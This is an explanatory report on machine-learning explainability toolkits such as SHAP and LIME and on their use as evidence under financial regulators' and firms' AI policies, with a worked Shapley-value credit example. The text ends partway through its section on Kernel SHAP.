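# Explainability toolkits for machine-learning models and their use as evidence of compliance with internal AI policies

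## What explainability toolkits and internal AI policies are

An explainability toolkit is software that computes explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions. A bank might run one on a credit model to find out which facts about an applicant lowered the score, how the score would move if those facts changed, or what change would have turned a refusal into an approval. Model developers use the tools to find faults. Organisations also file the output as evidence that a model complies with their internal AI policy, the binding rules they set for building, approving, using and monitoring AI systems. The strength of that evidence depends on how the tool produced the explanation and what the policy requires.

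### Readable models and black boxes

A machine-learning model learns from past cases how to make a prediction from inputs called features, such as income or the number of late payments. A model is directly interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow the whole path from features to prediction. *AI FAQS*, a plain-language guide from FinRegLab, a US research centre on financial technology, gives the example of a small decision tree for loans. The tree first splits applications at $100,000. Below that amount, applicants with fewer than five credit cards count as low risk and all others as high risk. Above it, the cut-off is three cards.

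Developers often get more accurate predictions by averaging many trees or by passing the features through the layers of a neural network. Practitioners call these models black boxes because nobody can trace a prediction by reading them. The technique alone doesn't determine whether a model is readable, because developers can restrict the model before training to keep it so. FinRegLab describes one restriction that credit modellers often use, the monotonicity constraint, which forces the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Without it, a model may predict that people who use almost none of their available credit are riskier than people who use a moderate amount, and a lender may refuse an applicant for borrowing too little. The constraint prevents such refusals, but it also discards any real information in the pattern.

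Explanations of black-box models are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after training. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model refused a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. One post hoc technique is to train a simple "surrogate" model to imitate the complex one and then interpret the surrogate. FinRegLab cautions that the imitation is not guaranteed to be accurate. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and a low-fidelity explanation can look as clear as a good one.

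### Two words without agreed meanings

Policies often require that a model be "explainable" or "interpretable", but official bodies define the two words in opposite ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, defines explainability as why a model produced an output and interpretability as how its inner workings produced it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reverses the definitions, using explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". It is part of a risk framework that NIST is now revising. *Managing explanations* notes the conflict in a footnote.

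A policy that requires "explainable" models without defining the word lets one team file a description of the model's mechanism while another files reasons for individual decisions, and both can cite a respectable authority. Explainability is also a matter of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor's honest answer to whether a model is explainable may be "yes, to a certain extent", so a policy also needs some threshold.

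In this report, "explainability" covers any account of how or why a model reached its output. A model is "directly interpretable" only if a person can understand it without a separate method to explain it.

### The main toolkits

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a free library. Its maintainers say on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, that it can explain the output of any machine-learning model. The user supplies a trained model, the cases to explain and a reference group, also called background data, to compare them with. For each case, the library returns a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature measuring how much it contributed to the prediction. The numbers are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

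SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list new versions in March and May 2026. Anyone who relies on older output has reason to check the notes, because a March 2025 version corrected wrong values for some tree models with missing data. The May 2026 version added a log message that appears when the library uses only a sample of the background data. An attribution on file is therefore hard to check later unless it comes with a version number and a description of the background data.

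LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one case at a time. It makes slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's predictions for them, fits a simple model to the results and returns the features that mattered most for cases close to the original. This requires access to query the model. For data in tables, such as credit records, the user must also supply the training data, or statistics computed from it, so that LIME can vary each feature on a realistic scale. The original Python package was last released in June 2020 but is still downloaded about 112,700 times a week, according to DepScope's *lime*, a package-tracking page. A separate version for the R programming language was updated more recently, on 16 October 2026, according to CRAN's *lime* (2026).

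Other toolkits bundle several methods. The broadest is AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), which began at IBM. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists methods for summarising a dataset, training directly interpretable models and explaining finished models (including SHAP and LIME), so the inputs and outputs vary with the method. AIX360 also offers two measures of explanation quality. Its weakness is its age, since version 0.3.0 was still the newest in Trusted-AI's *Releases* in November 2025. Its SHAP component requires Python 3.6, while SHAP itself now requires 3.11 or later.

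InterpretML, from Microsoft Research, can explain black-box models, but it is distinctive for its Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that is directly interpretable. The user supplies training data rather than a finished model and gets a new model that adds up a separate, plottable effect for each feature, plus effects for some pairs of features. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine as a modern form of an older statistical technique, the generalised additive model. Version 0.7.7 of InterpretML came out on 14 March (InterpretML, 2026).

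Captum is a toolkit for explaining neural networks built with the PyTorch library. Many of its methods need access to the network's internals, so a validator who can only send queries to a supplier's model cannot use them. The user supplies the network, an input and a baseline, and receives a score for each element of the input. In an example from PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, a toy network with three inputs and an all-zero baseline yields scores of −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01, which means that all three inputs lowered the output and the second lowered it most. Some methods also return an estimate of their own approximation error. Anaconda's *captum* dates the latest package update to 17 April 2026, though the developers have retired the companion tool Captum Insights.

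Seldon's Alibi toolkit can explain a model's prediction for a given case with counterfactuals (small changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision) or "anchors" (if-then conditions under which the prediction nearly always stays the same). In January 2024, the project moved from an open-source licence to one that restricts commercial use, and Seldon advertised production access at $18,000 a year. The release history of Alibi (2024) ends in April of that year.

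The big cloud providers built similar functions into their platforms, and two are now withdrawing. Google stopped developing Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. It suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives, although LIME's Python package has had no release in six years. According to Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Clarify availability change*, AWS closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features. Microsoft removed an older explanations tab from its Azure service in March 2025. In Microsoft's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025), a staff moderator sent users to the Responsible AI dashboard, which Microsoft says combines explanations with fairness assessment, error analysis and counterfactuals.

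An organisation whose policy names one of the withdrawn services must preserve the old output, amend the policy and check that the replacement gives comparable results. Clarify's files include a table of attributions for individual cases, global scores, charts and the baselines for later monitoring, and AWS tells customers to keep these files if they need them for audit trails. AWS also discloses that Clarify runs on the SHAP library, so a validator who checks a Clarify result by running SHAP is repeating the calculation with the same engine. This can catch a wrong setting but cannot test the method.

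### Internal AI policies and the people who apply them

Risk, legal, compliance and technical staff typically draft an internal AI policy, and senior management or the board approves it. The policy sorts AI systems by risk, specifies what a team must file before launch and names who can approve a system or grant an exception. Law and regulation shape much of the content, but an organisation can set stricter rules than the law requires.

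Banks have the longest experience, through model risk management, which is the practice of testing, approving and monitoring models so that their errors or misuse do not cause harm. The riskiest models get the closest scrutiny, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the models facing the strongest demand for explanation are therefore the most difficult to explain.

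Three roles recur in internal AI policies. The developer builds the model, documents its data, assumptions and limits, and usually runs the explainability toolkit. An independent validator, who did not help build the model, judges whether it suits its purpose. This includes assessing conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, data and learned relationships make sense for the model's use. The internal auditor checks whether the organisation follows its own rules. Auditors do not generally reassess each model, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point to some guidelines that also call for an independent review of a model's soundness.

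The developer who produces a SHAP chart chooses the reference group and settings behind it. A careful validator reruns the analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the ranking of features holds up. The auditor checks that the chart belongs to the model version in use and that the validator signed off before launch. If the validator only reads the chart and agrees with it, the auditor can find a complete file even though nobody has tested the explanation.

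### Four compliance claims

A compliance claim is a statement that the organisation must support with records. Explanations most often serve to support four of them.

**The organisation knows the model's main drivers, and they are sensible.** The usual record is a global ranking of features, which a tool can build by averaging the size of many local attributions. A person who knows the business has to judge whether the ranking is sensible. Even a correct ranking describes only the cases used to compute it. FinRegLab observes that the ten most important features in the training sample may not reveal why a model suddenly deteriorates when economic conditions or the pool of applicants change.

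**The reasons given to affected people are accurate.** This claim rests on local explanations. A lender may base the reasons in a refusal letter (an "adverse action notice" in US law) on the largest negative attributions, or offer a counterfactual. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that the bank would have approved the mortgage had average debt been 15% lower. A global ranking of features can't support this claim, because a feature that matters little on average may have decided the individual case.

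**Forbidden features, or stand-ins for them, do not drive decisions.** An attribution can show that a model uses a forbidden feature, but stand-ins are harder to detect. If a lender leaves ethnicity out of the data, there is no attribution for ethnicity, but postcode may carry much of the same information. According to Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, users cannot tell from attributions alone whether a model is fair or unbiased. Evidence that forbidden features and their stand-ins do not drive decisions therefore has to include a comparison of outcomes between groups, with attributions used to suggest where a disparity might come from.

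**The model's behaviour has not shifted since approval.** A monitoring tool can recompute attributions on live cases and compare them with those from the time of approval. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes alerts that go out when the values move past a set threshold. An alert does not prove that the model has changed, since a new mix of applicants can move the averages on its own. The absence of an alert does not prove that the predictions are still accurate, because attributions come from the model and its inputs and take no account of whether borrowers repaid. If late payments become a weaker predictor of default, the attributions can stay steady while the predictions get worse, and only a comparison with actual repayments will reveal the decline.

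### A sample clause and its record

Suppose a lender's policy contains this invented clause:

> Before a credit model goes into use, its developer must file a list of the ten features with the largest average effect on the score. An independent validator must confirm that each effect runs in the direction a lending expert would expect, and must resolve any exception in writing.

The compliance record begins with the model's version number, the date and the software used, for example SHAP 0.52.0. It identifies the 4,000 recent applications that the developer explained and the reference group of 1,000 approved applicants, then lists the ten features with the average size and direction of each effect. In the note that follows, the validator reports that she repeated the analysis with a reference group drawn from all applicants, and nine of the ten features stayed on the list. She also found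 that the score rose with the number of recent credit enquiries, where a lending expert would expect it to fall. The developer traced this to a promotional campaign in the training data, added a monotonicity constraint, retrained the model and filed a new ranking under a new version number. The validator tested the new ranking and signed it. A year later, the auditor compares that version number with the one in production, and the date of the signature with the date of launch.

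## What policies and regulators ask organisations to show

Few regulators write rules as specific as the invented clause above. Most describe what an organisation should understand about its models and let it choose the evidence. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) suggested that financial authorities state what they expect of explanations and advise firms on how to choose an explanation technique and judge whether it works. Several authorities have since stated their expectations, but advice on judging a technique is still scarce, so an organisation usually has to set its own standard for this in its policy.

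### US guidance on bank models

Large US banks built their model policies around SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

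The guidance mentions explanations in its passage on conceptual soundness. The agencies write that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A validator therefore has clear grounds for filing SHAP output as evidence that a black-box credit model has sensible main drivers. But the agencies do not define interpretability measures, name any tool or set a standard of accuracy. A bank could also follow the guidance without computing any explanations, because the agencies offer benchmarking (comparison with another model) as an alternative.

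The guidance is also relevant to who examines the output. The agencies describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A chart that only the model's developer has looked at does not meet that description, regardless of the quality of the tool that produced it.

SR 26-2 has little legal force of its own. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote allows action against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner should therefore not fault a bank merely because its validation report contains no interpretability measures. Staff must still produce these measures if the bank's own policy requires them, and the agencies consider internal audit responsible for checking that the bank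 carries out such policies.

The OCC rescinded its handbook booklet on model risk management in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2. The booklet, published in 2021, contained an older and fuller test of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes. It also called for a judgement on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. A bank whose policy cites the booklet now has to decide whether to keep that test as its own rule. There is a good case for keeping it, because it requires validators to consider what an explanation is for.

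### Generative and agentic AI in US banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance applies to other machine-learning models, such as an ordinary credit-scoring model.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, issued on 4 November 2026, partly fills the gap. Its title is the term the US government now uses for AI in general. It gives examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI in everyday business, including credit decisions. The OCC notes that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to other models.

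Explainability is only one of many factors that a bank may weigh when it classifies the risk of a use under the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. Others include the system's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the decision. The OCC puts consequences ahead of technical sophistication, so a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, complexity raises a model's inherent risk. A bank that uses a single risk scale for all its systems will have to reconcile the two approaches.

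For uses with serious consequences, the OCC points to limits on autonomy, stronger controls, direct human oversight and more independent validation. Morrison Foerster stress that none of this creates new expectations for banks. A bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans is therefore not told what explanation to file. The OCC's spring risk report, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), does list "lack of explainability" among the governance challenges of advanced AI. The three agencies announced in April that they would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

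### Insurance, the UK, Canada and India

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) goes further and names particular tools. In a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, it suggests that insurers could deploy a complex AI system if they also use explainability tools such as Shapley values or LIME and keep the tools' limits in view. Where the risk is high or the tools fall short, an insurer could consider a simpler model, or use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune its traditional models. If the insurer still can't reach the level of explainability it wants, the IAIS looks for documented substitutes, such as tighter data management and human oversight.

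The IAIS expects auditors and supervisors to need more technical detail than policyholders. In one of its examples, an insurer tells a customer that their premium was influenced 40% by driving history, 30% by vehicle type and 20% by location. An auditor would also need to know what these percentages are shares of and which reference group the insurer compared the customer with. Running SHAP follows an IAIS suggestion, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are right.

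In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Under its 2023 principles for banks, a lack of explainability adds to a model's complexity, which helps determine how much scrutiny the model gets. The PRA also expects banks to communicate a model's merits and limitations to the people who use it. A SHAP chart in the validation file does not meet that expectation if the credit officers who act on the model's score do not know where the score is unreliable.

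In the 2023 draft of its Guideline E-23, Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found this expectation stated explicitly in only one of the national guidelines they reviewed. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Firms that based their policies on the 2023 draft have until then to check them against the final version.

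India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), comes closest to asking for a measurable standard. In the June 2026 draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, the RBI told banks and other financial firms to define explainability thresholds for all their AI models, with higher thresholds for models that drive material decisions or significantly affect customers. It defined explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way, which is roughly what a feature attribution provides. The RBI left firms to set the thresholds. A lender might require, for example, that at least eight of a model's ten main features stay in the top ten when the validator changes the reference group.

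The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), firms should have a board committee approve every high-risk model and should have bought-in models independently validated even when the supplier has certified them. The June wording was a consultation draft, so a firm should take its explainability clause from the December text.

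Regulators differ most over bought-in models that the buyer can't inspect. In SR 26-2, the US agencies accept that a supplier may withhold code, data or methodology, but still consider it sound practice to understand the model's conceptual soundness. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Tools such as LIME, which only need to query the model, can help a buyer in Japan or the US, but they are unlikely to satisfy the Emirati rule because a list of influential features falls well short of full understanding.

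### Reasons for the person affected

Duties to customers are stricter than the guidance on validation, because many of them come from statute. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to send adverse action notices that give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. FinRegLab also describes validating that an explanation technique is reliable in the context where a lender uses it. A lender with a black-box model therefore needs evidence about both the explanation method and the explanations it produces.

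In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the duty to complex algorithms, taking the view that a lender may not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender whose policy cites the circular should check that it still stands. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circular. Better Markets (2026), a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said the statute already requires specific, accurate reasons and urged regulators to reject complexity as an excuse.

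The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the relevant data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

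That suggestion is in effect a counterfactual explanation. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons, which they often derive from attributions. A lender active in both markets may therefore need two kinds of local explanation for the same model, and evidence that one is accurate does not show that the other is.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring of individuals. Under Article 13, the supplier must design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This affects whether a lender can know the main drivers of a model it has bought. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An attribution covers only part of this,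 since the organisation must also describe how its staff used the score.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the design duties, so lawyers have to check its starting date separately. The privacy-law right that the court applied in C-203/22 is already in force.

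In India, the RBI's draft also proposed mandatory disclosure to customers when AI drives a financial decision, according to the Data Security Council of India (DSCI, 2026). Telling customers that a model was involved does not explain why it refused them.

### Discrimination and changes after approval

The documents mostly favour other evidence over explainability toolkits for showing that forbidden features and their stand-ins do not drive decisions. The RBI's draft called for a fairness assessment where a model could treat some customer groups unfairly, followed by recalibration or redesign if necessary. Better Markets argue that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking stand-ins, and that disparate-impact analysis, which compares outcomes between groups, is often the only way to detect this. They want Congress to write disparate-impact analysis into law before executive action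 weakens it further.

The RBI draft also called for firms to ensure that models do not rely on spurious correlations. Feature attributions can help validators find correlations to investigate. For example, if an attribution shows that a credit model gives heavy weight to the hour when people apply, a validator can ask whether that relationship has any sensible basis.

When regulators address changes after a model's approval, they focus mainly on performance. SR 26-2 describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Evidence that a model's attributions are stable can supplement these checks but not replace them.

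It can also be unclear when a model has changed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that model risk rules prescribe a process for changes but do not define what counts as a change in an AI model, and some models update themselves as new data arrive. Under the RBI's draft, each firm would have to define a material change, and any such change would require new validation and approval. Firms would also have to log versions and approvals, and keep retired models in their inventory, along with the documentation, for at least ten years. Explanations on file would have to stay readable for that long, even if the supplier had withdrawn the toolkit.

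### Voluntary standards and published policies

Organisations outside finance often build their policies on voluntary standards. Under NIST's risk framework, organisations should ensure that "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented" and that its output is interpreted in context. A team that files only a SHAP chart has met only part of this outcome. The framework has no pass mark, so an auditor can test little if a policy merely requires "alignment with NIST".

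ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023, and an organisation can get an independent certificate for meeting it. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and the effects on people, and keep records. An annex lists transparency and explainability as possible objectives. The certificate covers the management system, meaning the organisation's procedures for handling AI. It is good evidence that someone was responsible for reviewing explanations, but it does little to show that any particular explanation is accurate.

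The Canadian federal government's published policy for its own departments, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, requires them to give the people affected a meaningful explanation of "how and why the decision was made". This wording avoids the confusion over definitions that arises when a policy requires only "explainability". The requirements become stricter across four impact levels. At the lowest, general information about common results can be enough, for example on a website. At the two highest, the department must send an explanation with every refusal.

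The intelligibility clause of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (version 2, 2022) requires systems that inform decisions by or about people to be "designed to support stakeholder needs for intelligibility of system behavior". Product teams must identify these stakeholders, design the system so that they can interpret its behaviour, and document how the team will evaluate whether this works. Unlike the Canadian clause, for which the evidence is the explanations a department sent, Microsoft's clause calls for some sign that people understood, which no toolkit computes.

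### Whether better performance can excuse a weaker explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that explainability rules strict enough to ban complex models could deprive banks and insurers of tools that manage risk and serve clients better. Requiring intuitive results can even exclude correct ones. They cite two Dutch financial authorities on the rules for banks' capital models, which require "plausible and intuitive" estimates. An AI model can produce a counter-intuitive estimate of credit exposure that is more accurate than the traditional one.

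The proposal would first require a developer who wants to use a complex model to justify it over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs in a range of scenarios with very different inputs. If the complex model is unambiguously and significantly better, a supervisor could let the firm use it even though it does not fully meet the explainability standard, but only if the shortfall is limited. The supervisor would also consider the risk of the use.

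In return, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest, the firm would accept safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable and repeatable, some by outside parties, along with continuous monitoring, better data governance and human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions, and firms would have to be ready to withdraw a high-impact model quickly once a flaw appeared. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, complex AI would be allowed only for certain kinds of exposure, or the resulting requirement would have a stricter minimum.

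These safeguards limit the damage a poorly understood model can do, but they don't show why it makes its decisions. A model that consistently undervalues applicants from one district will pass a stability test. A human reviewer who sees only a score has little basis for overruling it. In lending, the performance figures are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

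The premise of a trade-off is also disputable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, according to which complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. Where the two perform equally well, there is no case for a waiver.

Consumer groups object on other grounds. The US National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) maintains that AI does not change the need for strong consumer protection laws. Better Markets wants the agencies to include generative and agentic AI in SR 26-2, because excluding them leaves banks to govern the least understood systems themselves. In November, the group criticised the OCC's new framework for failing to address the risk that AI models reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan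 applicants* (2026) quotes Better Markets' AI director, Evan LeFlore, asking of banks that cannot explain a refusal, "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?" A week earlier, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

Part of this criticism concerns supervision more than law. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework confirms that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, which include the duty to give applicants specific reasons. The OCC also concedes that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but it gives examiners no firm requirement to enforce. The critics have a strong case on this point, because an applicant who receives a plausible but wrong reason has no way to discover the error.

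That duty also limits any waiver. A US supervisor could relax its demand for evidence of a credit model's main drivers, but it cannot release the lender from a statute. The proposal is easier to defend for a model that no customer needs explained, such as one that forecasts how much cash a bank's branches will need.

The RBI's draft already contained a version of the compromise. Where full explainability was not achievable, it called for enhanced validation, checks on outputs before use, continuous monitoring and limits on where the firm may use the model. Unlike the proposal from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it did not require the opaque model to perform better, so a firm could use one under these controls even if a directly interpretable model predicted just as well. An internal policy can close that gap by requiring the developer to file a comparison with the best directly interpretable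 model before asking for an exception.

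## How SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients divide a prediction among its inputs

To comply with rules that require a model's important factors, or the principal reasons for refusing an applicant, an organization must be able to measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all produce such measurements, but they compare the applicant with different cases and divide the joint effects of features differently. Two analysts can therefore report different attributions for the same applicant and model without either making a mistake.

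### A credit model with two features

Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from two yes-or-no features, late payments and high use of available credit. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{risk} = 0.05 + 0.10\,\text{late} + 0.05\,\text{highuse} + 0.20\,(\text{late} \times \text{highuse})$$

The model has only four possible predictions:

| | Low card use | High card use |
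|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Late payments | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The applicant has late payments and high card use, so the predicted risk is 0.40, which is 0.35 higher than for someone with neither. Late payments alone would add 0.10 and high card use alone would add 0.05. The other 0.20 appears only when both are present. Nothing in the model assigns it to either feature, so every attribution method needs a rule for dividing it.

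### Shapley values

SHAP treats the features as a team and uses Shapley values to divide the prediction among them, as Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is any set of features that leaves out $i$. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. $v(S)$ is the prediction when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ also switches to the applicant's value. $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). If the features switch in random order, the fraction is the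 probability that exactly those in $S$ switch before $i$.

The formula thus averages over all orders, and two features have only two possible orders. In this example, the reference is someone with no late payments and low card use, whose risk is 0.05. If late payments switch first, the risk rises to 0.15, and high card use then raises it to 0.40. In this order, late payments get 0.10 and card use gets 0.25. If card use switches first, it gets 0.05 and late payments get 0.30. The averages are 0.20 for late payments and 0.15 for card use, which add up to 0.35, the full difference between 0.40 and 0.05.

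Four properties single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference in every combination get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

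Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the example follows the same steps. Additivity lets us treat the model's three varying terms separately. Card use is a dummy in the term 0.10·late, so late payments get all of that 0.10. Likewise, card use gets all of the 0.05 in its own term. The two features are interchangeable in the joint term, so symmetry and efficiency give each half of the 0.20. The totals are again 0.20 for late payments and 0.15 for card use.

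The equal split of the joint effect is a convention, though a natural one. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people to divide a similar joint effect between a fever and a cough. An equal split was the most common answer, but some people gave more to one symptom.

Lundberg and Lee restated the properties for machine learning and emphasised consistency. If a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution must not fall. Some older measures of importance violate this property, including "gain", which credits a feature with the reduction in error at the points where a tree splits on it. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, one model predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and zero for everyone else.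 A second model adds 10 for every patient with a cough. Cough matters more in the second model, but gain ranks it below fever, while the average size of the Shapley values ranks it first. A policy that requires a list of a model's "top ten features" should name the measure, because a chart of gain from a tree-building package may rank the features differently from Shapley values.

The properties also appeal to auditors. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, applies SHAP to bank capital and presents efficiency as a guarantee that no part of the capital figure remains unexplained. This is arithmetically true, but giving all 0.35 to late payments would also leave nothing unexplained. Vadrevu also takes consistency to mean that a larger shock can't make a smaller contribution, but consistency compares two models on the same case. Within a single model, a larger input can get a smaller attribution, for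 instance if risk falls as income rises.

### How the reference group changes the answer

The four properties determine how to divide a difference among the inputs, but the difference itself depends on the choice of reference. Suppose the reference is someone with no late payments but high card use, whose risk is 0.10. Switching late payments to the applicant's value now adds 0.30, whichever input is switched first. Card use gets zero because it is the same for both people.

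When the reference group contains many people, the attribution is the average of the attributions calculated against each member. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants, of whom 600 had neither problem, 100 had only high card use, 100 had only late payments and 200 had both. It approves anyone with a predicted risk of 0.15 or less, which means everyone except the 200 with both problems.

| The applicant compared with | Average risk in the reference | Late payments | High card use |
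|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither problem | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Someone with only high card use | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Someone with only late payments | 0.150 | 0 | 0.250 |
| The 800 approved applicants | 0.069 | 0.188 | 0.144 |
| All 1,000 applicants | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.115 |

Every row is correct, in that its two attributions add up to the difference between 0.40 and the reference risk. But a refusal letter based on the second row would give late payments as the only reason, while one based on the third would give only high card use.

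Lenders face this choice too. According to FinRegLab, many SHAP methods use a random or unweighted sample of the development data by default. Many lenders override this and use approved applicants, because the notice has to explain why this person was refused. Others use everyone who applied. Official US commentary accepts two benchmarks, applicants at or just above the minimum passing score and the average of all applicants, and it also allows similar methods. In the example, the applicants who barely pass are those with late payments and low card use. Comparing the refused applicant with them gives the third row, while comparing with all applicants gives the fifth, where late payments come first. A lender can therefore follow the commentary with either benchmark, but the reasons it sends will differ.

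An attribution of zero also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. In the third row, late payments get zero because the applicant and the reference have the same value, yet without them the applicant's risk would fall from 0.40 to 0.10. A validator who uses attributions to look for a forbidden feature therefore needs a reference group in which that feature varies. If everyone in the group has the applicant's marital status, marital status will get zero no matter how heavily the model relies on it.

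### Why exact calculation is slow and how to avoid it

The Shapley formula needs a prediction for every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each feature added. Two features have $2^2 = 4$ sets, 14 have 16,384 and 30 have more than a billion. With a reference group, each set needs a prediction for every applicant in the group, so explaining one refusal by brute force with 14 features and 1,000 reference applicants takes about 16 million predictions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

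The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the features and average each feature's contribution across them. The estimate is right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. The program picks sets of features, gives those features the applicant's values and the rest the reference values, and records the prediction for each mixture. It then fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the attributions. A mixture with $|z|$ of the $n$ features at the applicant's values gets the weight

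$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

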